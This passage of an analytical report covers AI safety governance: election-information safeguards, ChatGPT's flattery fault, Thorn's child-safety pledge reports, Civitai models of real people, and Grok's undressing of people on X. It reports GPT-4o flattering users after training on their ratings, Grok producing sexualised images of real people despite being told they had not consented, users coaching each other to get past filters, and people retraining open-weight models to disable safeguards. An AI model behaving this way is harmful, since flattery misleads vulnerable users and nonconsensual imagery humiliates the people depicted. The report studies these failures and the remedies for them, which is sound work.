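Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several measures in Claude.ai, the company's consumer product. When a user asks about registration or polling places, a banner points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. Claude can also search the web if search is switched on. Otherwise, it relies on its training data, which may predate a change in a deadline. App makers who connect to Claude through the API don't automatically get the banner, and they have to decide whether to provide search.

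If the testers used the API, missing safeguards could explain some of Claude's errors. Anthropic's own tests don't settle the matter. In April, it tried more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms on two models, which searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. But a model can search and still misread what it finds or rely on an old page. The clearest test would be to ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day and record whether each answer used search.

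Anthropic and OpenAI also turned to a better source for their products, the voting information that TurboVote's publisher, Democracy Works, compiles with state and local election officials. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would use the group's database. By 20 October ChatGPT was using its data too, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Some answers in the October sample may date from before these changes. A live database is a much better remedy for this kind of fault than further training, because deadlines and polling places change and a retrained model would soon be out of date again. Other companies that use the models in their own products would need a similar connection.

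### Copies that nobody can update

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't patch that copy. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them. The developer may not even learn about a fault, because it doesn't see the conversations.

People may undo the fixes in a corrected version. Bengio and colleagues report that people have further trained many open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. A model host can remove copies from its own site, as Hugging Face did with the stray copy of LAION-5B, but not from people's computers.

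A GPT-4o supporter who writes as BlueBeba proposed in October 2026 that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models. OpenAI could keep the training data and methods secret and would no longer have to run the model. According to 量子位, BlueBeba accused the company of calling GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. Publication would let people keep a product they care about and let researchers study its faults. But OpenAI could never withdraw the model again if someone found a serious new problem.

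With open weights, a hospital or university that has the right skills can fix its own copy of a model without waiting for the developer. It can also keep a version it has tested instead of accepting an update like the one in April 2025. Ordinary users benefit only if someone makes the repair and persuades them to install it.

### Reports and ratings

Users helped cause the GPT-4o fault, but they also helped uncover it, and their complaints were part of the evidence that led OpenAI to act over that weekend. In a written report, a user can explain that ChatGPT praised a dangerous plan, whereas a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, too long or unwelcome. The people whom flattery harms most may be the least likely to complain, because they believe it.

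OpenAI could have used the ratings to find conversations worth examining, without training the model to earn more thumbs-up. It later wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Users could not have known how much weight the company would give their ratings, or that their approval could make the model worse for someone else. They could use custom instructions to tell ChatGPT to be more critical, but only if they had noticed the flattery, and only for their own accounts.

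## The 2024 child-safety pledge by AI companies and model hosts

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human got leading AI companies to commit publicly to Thorn's safety-by-design principles for child safety and to report regularly on their progress. OpenAI made its promises about ChatGPT later, on its own and after a failure, and outsiders could check only some of them.

Thorn (2025) lists eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which offers software for making pictures with other people's models, joined in July 2024. Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios. The list doesn't include Black Forest Labs, xAI or Hugging Face, although Hugging Face helped write the paper behind the principles.

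There is one principle for each of Thorn's three stages:

- Develop: keep abuse material out of the training data, test whether models can produce it, and mark AI-generated pictures so that investigators can recognise them.
- Deploy: check what users ask for and what they get, assess models before hosting them, and give other developers information about child safety.
- Maintain: keep abusive models and "nudify" tools (which undress people in photographs) off platforms and out of search results, invest in research, and remove abuse material.

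Thorn and All Tech Is Human wanted every company to report every three months. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. The others, which include the companies with the most money and staff, chose to report once a year.

### What the companies reported

Thorn's first annual report came out in October 2025 and covers the year to April 2025. Thorn sent the companies a survey but let them link to their existing reports instead. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only provided links, so Thorn's comparison leaves them out, including Stability AI, which paid for the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Anthropic and Google provided links and answered the survey. Thorn did not audit the answers.

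Thorn also offered to compare what each company had done with what it had promised, and to publish the gaps. The report lists unfinished work for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. It has no such list for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, but this doesn't mean they had finished, because Thorn published the analysis only for companies that chose to take part.

| Company | Some of the figures it reported | What they leave open |
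|---|---|---|
| Google | Over 19,000 adversarial test prompts, and over 700,000 model responses evaluated in 2024 | How many responses were unsafe |
| Anthropic | 859 detections of CSAM that users had uploaded | How much it failed to recognise |
| Mistral AI | No CSAM detected in uploads, 100% of datasets audited | Whether its tools would recognise CSAM |
| Invoke | 3,302 prompts seeking abuse material | What people do with its open-source version, which it can't monitor |
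| Metaphysic | No CSAM in its training data | Little, since film studios supply the data and staff review all of it |
| Civitai | 338,292 prompts seeking abuse material | How many it missed |
| Meta, OpenAI | No counts | How often their safeguards had to act |

We can't tell from these figures which company is safest. Google's figures measure effort. A large number of tests is good news only if the models passed them or Google fixed the problems it found. Anthropic's 859 detections, all of which it reported to NCMEC, show that people upload abuse images even to a chatbot that can't produce pictures. Google found more than 600 such uploads to its AI products in 2024. A low count may mean that few offenders use a product, or that the company has weak tools for finding them.

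Mistral's zero is hard to interpret because the company had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and relied on its own classifiers, whose accuracy it wouldn't disclose. Its 100% refers to a filter for adult content. Thorn points out that such a filter can miss abuse material, which often has low production values and may not show nudity.

Mistral, a signatory, also depended for image generation on Black Forest Labs, which had not signed the pledge. According to Thorn, Mistral had not yet confirmed what safeguards Black Forest Labs had against producing abuse images.

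The companies' answers on training data also differ considerably. Google found CSAM in datasets it was preparing in 2025 and reported it. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data, more than a year after Thiel's findings about LAION-5B. Meta skips its own filter for some sources if it has evidence, based partly on the platform's public statements, that the platform already screens for CSAM. That seems too trusting, because platforms that scan only new uploads can miss older images.

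### Civitai's two businesses

Civitai gave Thorn more figures than any other company did, and they show quite well what a model host can and can't do. People use the site to download models made by others. They can also run some models on Civitai's computers, which lets the company see the prompts and the resulting pictures.

On its own computers, Civitai checks prompts with a list of keywords and a classifier that also considers the user's earlier prompts. Staff review the flagged prompts. A user who seems to be trying to make abuse images gets a warning, and repeated attempts lead to a suspension. Civitai showed 1.69 million warnings, about five times the number of prompts it counted as violations, because it warns people before it is sure of their intent.

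Other classifiers check the finished pictures. Civitai detected 191 instances of AI-generated CSAM this way and reported them to NCMEC. That is far fewer than the 338,292 prompts, which may mean that the prompt filter works well. But Civitai puts the accuracy of its picture classifiers at only 75% to 80% and gives no figure for the abusive pictures they miss.

None of this helps once someone has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer. Civitai's only control over downloads is deciding which models to offer. It removed 282 models after finding that they could produce abuse material, and 15 of them later returned with safeguards. It also reported removing 258 models that people had optimised to produce such material and blocking 380 attempts to upload models of this kind. The 258 may overlap with the 282. Civitai keeps hashes of the banned files and checks its collection against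 them every day.

Civitai often learns about a bad model from its users, who must provide evidence that the model produced the offending content. This requirement is awkward for CSAM, because users can't legally make an image as evidence and have to come across one that somebody else has made.

A host can also let people use a model only on the host's own computers, rather than removing it or offering it for download. Civitai does this with certain models so that it can apply its filters and a "semi-permeable membrane", a small add-on that suppresses chosen concepts in a model's output. The model's original developer doesn't have to retrain anything. In 2024, Civitai declined to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 without evidence of misuse, but it was trying to extend the add-on to the whole family of 1.5 models.

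Thorn's list of what Civitai had not yet done is long. The company had not:

- tested new models for the ability to produce abuse material before offering them, or gone back over the models it already hosted;
- added safeguards to all the hosted models that have this ability, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its variants;
- matched pictures on its site against the hash lists of child-protection organisations;
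- found a consistent way to detect tools for nudifying children, although it had banned all nudify tools and removed 19;
- asked the makers of models to describe what they had done about child safety;
- shown warnings to people who searched the site for terms such as "child abuse model";
- made its labels hard to remove. Every picture from its own computers carries metadata about its origin, which people can strip out.

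Some of these tasks are difficult for a company of Civitai's size. It said that it lacked the hardware to test every model and that no technology existed to do so automatically. It was already spending about a quarter of its development time and nearly a fifth of its payroll on moderation tools. Showing a warning beside certain searches should be much easier, though Civitai said it was still working out which terms should trigger one and how to word it.

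### Training data that the host never sees

Thorn found no gap between what Civitai had promised on training data and what it had done, because Civitai doesn't develop its own models and so has no training data to clean. Invoke got the same result. This is fair to both companies, but it doesn't cover the thousands of models on Civitai's site. The pledge doesn't bind the people who made those models and chose the training pictures, and the host usually hasn't seen the pictures.

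Thorn suggests that Civitai ask uploaders how they cleaned their data, and refuse their models if the answers are vague or evidently false. Civitai was considering a simpler version in which uploaders would confirm that they had cleaned the data. It worried about annoying honest users and guiding offenders to models that lacked safeguards. Uploaders can also lie, so this measure would mainly catch careless ones.

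Civitai has more access to training data than Thorn's finding suggests, because it runs a service that adapts models to pictures users upload. It says it checked all of these datasets using metadata, commercial software and human reviewers, and found 74 instances of CSAM. It did not have the standard hash lists for these checks and was still trying to get access to them. We don't know what is in the data that people use to train models on their own computers.

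### Models of real people

The pledge is about children, but the same tools let people make sexual pictures of adults without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt measured how many models on Civitai and Hugging Face are made to imitate a particular person. All three were at the University of Oxford, and Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind at the time.

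Most such models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the image generator's own weights unchanged. Many makers said they had used as few as 20 pictures of the person. One video tutorial promised results in 15 minutes with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good home computer can have.

The researchers first collected every Civitai model with the tag "Celebrity". There were 34,439, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

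They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on the two sites, all based on Stable Diffusion or Black Forest Labs' Flux family, to see which imitated real people.

| Models that imitate a real person | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Based on Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Of these, 96% depicted women. The two sites aren't strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample contains only LoRA models. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they couldn't say how many of the models produce convincing or sexual ones. Some descriptions made the purpose clear, however. The maker of one model of a pornographic actress wrote that its training data was explicit and that most of its images would be too.

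Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but they applied only to what visitors could see on the site, such as the sample pictures beside a model. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole: a model that could produce nude pictures of an actress was allowed as long as she was dressed in the samples.

Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and took this as a sign that Civitai enforced its rule against them well. Names and tags are weak evidence, since people who make such models have good reason to disguise them. Civitai's blocked uploads are better evidence that it was trying to enforce the rule. For models of adults, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts demand proof of consent and ban the small group of people who upload the most.

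### What the payment companies changed

Civitai went further than that within months, under pressure from payment companies. Earlier in 2025 it had stopped people from earning money with content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. It still lost its card processor in May. From 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz, the currency they spend on generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

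On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, including non-sexual ones. A copy of the notice, *Policy Update* (2025), calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. A competitor, Tensor.Art, then placed what it said were temporary restrictions on pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* attributes that decision to payment companies too.

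Payment companies can cut off a site's income, so a host that depends on card payments has to listen to them. But they don't train, host or run any of these models and can't judge one against another, so the resulting rule was blunt and also banned models for mocking politicians. Civitai could have deleted the models years earlier, since doing so needed no new technology and many of their makers had already labelled them "Celebrity".

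### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change, according to a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Civitai had given the makers a short time to retrieve their work, and hundreds of users organised on Discord to save as much as they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that these users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", and built a separate website where people could look up a deleted model and find the new copy.

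Removal made the models harder to find but couldn't destroy them, because they had already been downloaded millions of times. Someone who searches Hugging Face for an actress's name won't see these copies and has to know about the other website. Casual users are therefore less likely to come across them, though determined users will hardly be affected. Makers of new models have also lost their main audience.

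Hosts could make copying harder by sharing hashes of the models they remove. Thorn already keeps a list of hashes for models optimised to make CSAM, and Invoke uses it to block them. The archive's users could look models up by hash, so Hugging Face could probably have found many of the copies with a list from Civitai. However, these are exact hashes, so a small change to a file would prevent a match.

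Hugging Face would also have to want to remove the models. Hawkins and colleagues read its policy as forbidding content about people who haven't consented, while 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. In July 2025 a spokeswoman told Transformer, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the company was always looking for content that broke its rules, and invited people to report specific cases. The company's executives had written in an article on deepfake pornography that "responsibility lies with society as a whole".

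That answer is weaker for tools that run on Hugging Face itself. The site has "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined the most prominent Spaces for editing images. The group gave the tools an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to make her topless. Seven of the top nine complied, while Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking their output. The group also monitored users' requests and found that 73% were sexual and some targeted minors.

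Hugging Face could fix this without tracking down copies, by putting a filter in front of a Space or switching the Space off, as Civitai does with the models on its own computers. In a letter of 30 July 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face what review it had carried out before such tools became public.

### Testing without breaking the law

The law limits how a host can check a model before offering it. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, or attempting to, even to test a safeguard. Meta said its tests were as extensive as the law allowed and that it believed they were highly effective. The restriction affects image and video generators most. Anthropic could report testing all of its models partly because Claude produces only text.

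In July 2026 researchers at MIT and Thorn presented a way around this for LoRA models, which WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes. It works in four steps:

1. The tester feeds random numbers into the model instead of a prompt.
2. The software records how the LoRA's extra weights change the model's internal processing, and stops before a picture forms.
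3. It averages the changes from several points inside the model into a kind of fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of LoRAs already known to make CSAM, other harmful pictures or harmless ones.

The method, called Gaussian probing, identified every LoRA made to generate CSAM across the three types of model in the test. It needs little enough computing power for a host to run it on thousands of uploads, so it could provide the automatic check that Civitai said it lacked. It may be less accurate on a live site, where makers may alter their files to escape detection. Because it looks for specialised models, it wouldn't settle whether a general-purpose generator can make abuse images by combining other concepts.

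In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the law instead, through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups such as the IWF to test models for this ability. Authorised testers could test for it directly, whereas Thorn's test provides only indirect evidence, and could check whether methods like Gaussian probing are accurate. They would have to keep the resulting pictures secure, and somebody might have to look at them. An American host would gain little unless a British tester shared the results, because the US ban would still apply to its own staff.

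### Thorn's lessons and the new standards

Thorn calls hosts and search engines "untapped chokepoints" in its review of the first year. Hosts don't consistently evaluate models before offering them, and search engines still lead people to nudify tools. In 2024, Google removed more than a million web addresses from its search results because of CSAM, but it can't delete the pages themselves. OpenAI uses a list from the IWF to keep known abuse pages out of ChatGPT's search, and says it also blocks nudify sites.

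Thorn's other lessons mostly match what the companies' answers show. Developers need tools made for CSAM, because adult-content filters miss some of it. Labels on AI-generated pictures help police tell whether there is a real child to rescue. But simple metadata is too easy to remove, and almost no open-source releases use labels. Thorn also wants companies to apply the same data cleaning and testing to open-weight models as to their closed ones, and governments to allow safe partnerships for testing.

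Thorn has since tried to make the pledge more exact. In December 2025, it released a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, which Thorn says extends the existing principles and adds practices for newer kinds of abuse. OpenAI published its own child-safety blueprint in April 2026. A common standard has an advantage over one company's plan because auditors can hold every company to the same list.

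Thorn has also led work on such a standard at IEEE, the engineering association that developed the Wi-Fi standard. The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to a ballot. The draft is a "recommended practice", so IEEE's approval alone wouldn't oblige anyone to follow it. But a company in Mistral's position could use it to ask the supplier of its image generator specific questions.

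## Grok's undressing of real people on X

xAI was not among the companies that signed the child-safety pledge. Its chatbot Grok has a public account on X, where people can ask it something in a reply and everyone can read the answer. In late December 2025, X let users ask this account to edit pictures, including photographs that strangers had posted. Users soon had Grok putting women and children in bikinis, removing their clothes and placing them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results for anyone to see.

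### From launch to restrictions

The companies opened image generation and editing to every user in December, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the pictures.

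X began by warning its users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that at the start of January, X's safety account said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. The warning treated users as if they had uploaded the content themselves, although Grok's own account was posting it.

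X then limited image creation to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on edits that undress people on 14 January, according to a report carried by Newswav. The New York Times dates the first change to 8 January. X said nobody would now be able to ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Malaysia and Indonesia had meanwhile announced temporary bans on Grok.

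In a post of 14 January, Musk wrote that Grok users who had switched on adult content should be able to get upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones", as in an R-rated film (quoted in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Popular AI, 2026). This distinction is reasonable, but the software has to recognise which people are real.

### How many pictures Grok made

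The best-known estimates come from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies hate and falsehoods online.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok made | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Sexualised images of women |
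| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

CCDH sorted its sample using AI. It counted a picture as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures were sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to 3,002,712. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its lower total does not really conflict with CCDH's, because the Times left out men and children, covered two fewer days and aimed for a conservative count.

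The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but the number is an estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's definition of "sexualised" isn't the legal definition of CSAM.

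We also can't tell from these totals how many people were wronged, because CCDH did not assess consent. Its 3 million may include pictures that adults made of themselves, or of people who don't exist. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual pictures of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. We can't apply that share to the 3 million, because the two studies measured different things. But the posts make it hard to believe that most people were editing pictures of themselves.

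For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work to make than a picture, so the counts aren't equivalent, but Grok's account posted more than 43,000 pictures within days, and they reached people who had never looked for them.

In January, on the day California's attorney general opened an inquiry, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made by Grok, according to Sherwood News. His denial left out most of what people were complaining about. It doesn't necessarily contradict CCDH's count, which also included pictures of children in underwear or swimwear.

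### What each party could have done

The companies had many more options than the people in the photographs.

| Measure | Who could apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests | xAI, X | Users find other wording |
| Filter finished pictures | xAI, X | Borderline pictures get through |
| Block edits of real people | xAI, X | Also stops harmless edits |
| Keep edited pictures off Grok's public account | X | People can still make them in private |
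| Charge for image tools | xAI, X | Abusers can pay |
| Suspend, report or sue users | X, xAI | The picture already exists |
| Report a picture | The person depicted, other users | Depends on how fast X responds |

When someone asks Grok outright to take a woman's clothes off, a request filter can block the request before the system uses computing power to generate the picture. The filter has more trouble with indirect wording, and The Guardian reported that users were coaching one another on prompts. A filter on the finished picture doesn't depend on the wording. For edits, xAI can also compare the original photograph with the result, since it holds both. If a woman is wearing a coat in the original and a bikini in the result, the software can detect the change without having to infer the user's intent.

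A photograph and a request to edit it don't show whether the woman pictured has agreed. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context, since a swimwear shop and a stalker might ask for the same edit. The simplest answer is to block this kind of edit for every photograph of a real person. The shop would have to use something else, but that inconvenience is minor compared with allowing an edit that can humiliate someone in front of everyone they know.

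X also had context that the model lacked. It knows which account posted a photograph and which is asking to change it, so it could have let people edit only pictures they had posted themselves. This wouldn't have stopped users from saving a stranger's photograph and posting it themselves, but it would have removed the easiest method, which was to reply to a woman's post.

In January, 35 US attorneys general asked for a weaker version of this. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reports that their letter demanded that X let people stop Grok's account from replying to their posts or editing their pictures at someone else's request. An opt-out like this helps only those who know about it. A block on the edit itself also protects someone who has never used X but whose photograph an acquaintance uploads.

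The attorneys general also insisted that the new safeguards do more than put such pictures behind a paywall. Charging significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, and it may also discourage people who don't want their payment details attached to a request. But a paywall doesn't check whether an edit is acceptable, and anyone willing to pay could carry on.

Account penalties have a similar limit. They can remove a persistent abuser and deter others, but X has to find the abuse first. A moderator who spent one minute on each of 3 million pictures would need about 28 years of full-time work. Penalties at this scale therefore require automatic detection, and a company with a classifier that can find the pictures after Grok posts them might as well run it beforehand.

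The people in the photographs could do very little in advance except take their pictures off the internet. Afterwards they could complain, as one woman did on 5 January when she wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself. But almost 30% of the images of children that CCDH found were still available a week or more after someone had flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Many stayed accessible at separate web addresses even after X had removed the posts.

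### How well the January restrictions held

The restrictions worked best on Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January the account was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's own app and website had no such limits and went on making sexual pictures in private.

Reuters then tested the chatbot more systematically. Nine reporters sent it a series of prompts after X had announced the curbs, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) published the results on 3 February. Malwarebytes gives the counts:

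- In the first round, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them.
- In a later round it did so for 29 of 43 prompts, even when the reporters said that the person had not consented.
- Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could easily be chance. The reporters also wrote their prompts to imitate abuse, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary use of Grok led to such pictures. The comparison with other companies is more informative because it shows that a general-purpose system could refuse these requests with the technology of the time.

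A reprint of the story, LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. X had therefore dealt with the publicly visible part of the problem. People whose pictures Grok still edited in private were worse off in one respect, because they might never find out.

The Verge found another gap after the curbs when its reporter uploaded photographs of himself and Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The website did not require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The test is weaker in one way because the reporter had consented, but Grok had no way to verify that. If the filter did treat women and men differently, the developers had probably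 built it around the complaints they had received rather than a general rule about real people.

There is less evidence for the rest of the year. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make nonconsensual sexual pictures and advised users on how to get past its limits. However, Popular AI notes that Virginia's investigators had got inconsistent results shortly before the state went to court. A safeguard that works only sometimes may discourage casual users, but determined users can try again.

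### The case against the users

Users chose a victim, such as a classmate or a colleague, found a photograph of her and asked Grok to undress her. Many of them could see from earlier replies what would happen next. Some of these acts may have been crimes. A person who does this with Grok might also do it with another tool, and the spread of open-weight models showed that blocking one company's service leaves others available. Punishing the abuser can protect the victim from that person on every service, while a filter protects her only on the service that uses it.

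xAI took this view to court in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM in breach of its terms of service. He was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI said that he had engineered his prompts to defeat its safeguards, and asked for damages and a permanent court order against him.

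If that is what happened, he carries much of the blame. On 23 November, X's safety team extended the same argument to the whole episode, saying that users had deliberately got around the safeguards. This is much less convincing, because most accounts describe a photograph and a few plain words, with no trick. The Reuters reporters told Grok outright that the person would be humiliated, and it made the pictures anyway, so the usual toolmaker's defence of not knowing what the customer intends does not fit those requests.

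### The case against the companies

In this case, unlike most others about generated images, the same group of companies ran the model, produced the pictures and posted them from Grok's account. A company that sells photo-editing software never sees what its customers make, and a social network normally receives files that somebody else created. X's rules already banned nonconsensual sexual pictures, and the City of Baltimore (2026) argued in a lawsuit that the companies were themselves breaking those rules through Grok.

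The numbers are also evidence against blaming only the users. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, and X's users can't have become that much more abusive over the New Year. The difference was a new, free tool that people could use by replying to a post, and an owner who had shown everyone what it could do. After X changed the tool again, the surge in public output ended within weeks, which no campaign against individual users could have achieved so quickly.

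The attorneys general made a similar judgement in their January letter. They accepted that other AI services had problems and that "bad actors" were also involved, but thought Grok "merits special attention" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). They cited evidence that Grok had encouraged such pictures and made them easy to produce.

Courts have yet to decide whether the companies intended this. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that they removed standard safeguards and advertised a "spicy mode" to win users for a product that lagged behind its competitors, and it calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Internal documents suggest at least neglect. According to Vergnolle, who cites The Washington Post, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, for a product with tens of millions of monthly users.

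On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI (now part of SpaceX as SpaceX Super Intelligence) under state consumer protection laws. Both states say the companies misled people about the safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The deception claim is easier to prove, because a court can compare what the companies promised with what the product did and doesn't have to decide who "made" a picture. But a company that promised nothing would have less to fear from that claim, so Oregon's additional claim is closer to requiring safety by design.

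The penalties could be large or trivial, depending partly on how the courts count violations. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. An order to change the product could matter more than the money, especially if it covered the app and website as well as the account on X.

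People shown in the pictures have also sued. Several plaintiffs said in November that Grok had made naked images from photographs taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). A claim in London's High Court also tests whether the developer is legally responsible for what its users make.

xAI's best argument is about the breadth of the rules. In July it sued to stop a Minnesota law against nudification technology, which it called too broad and a restriction on free speech, according to Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*. A badly written ban could catch medical illustration or art, and a company facing heavy penalties would probably block more than the law required. But a rule against undressing an identifiable person without consent is much narrower than a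 rule against nudity. Musk's own statement of 14 January drew nearly the same line.

xAI can sue a user and still be responsible for its product, so it could win its case in Texas and lose the others. The man in that case may have worked hard to get around a safeguard, but Grok had hardly any safeguards against the plain requests users made in early January.

### What British law could reach

British law already banned sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, and possessing such images of children. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, according to a notice by Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator. The ban on requests matters for chatbots because a user might argue that the software created the image, but can't deny having asked for it.

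The new offence came too late to apply to the flood of pictures. In early January, a person who asked for a picture of an adult could have broken the law by sharing it, but on X Grok's account posted the picture, so prosecutors might have had to show that the user caused the sharing. Many of the pictures may also fall outside the offence. CCDH's count, for example, included pictures of people in swimwear, which the law doesn't necessarily treat as intimate.

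The companies' duties come from the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group, so it must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering such content, and remove it quickly once X knows about it. These duties applied to the pictures that Grok's account posted in threads.

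The Act doesn't cover a chatbot at all if its users can't share content with each other through it, it doesn't search the web, and it can't make pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, a picture it makes in private without a web search generally falls under the Act only if it is pornographic. The duty is then to check ages so that children can't see the picture, which doesn't protect the adult shown in it.

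Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. From 6 February, a man who asked the Grok app to undress his neighbour would be committing a crime, but Ofcom could not act against the company for making the picture. If he asked for the same picture on X, Ofcom could act against X.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could partly fill the gap. It opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had safeguards against making harmful pictures from personal data. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the editing takes place, so whether the user shares the result matters less under data protection law.

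Ofcom said that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament, and that ministers were looking at how to regulate chatbots. Its October update on the X case doesn't mention any such change, but Ofcom would have had little reason to mention one there, because the case doesn't concern the standalone service. A law passed after January would be unlikely to apply to the pictures Grok made that month.

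### Ofcom's investigation of X

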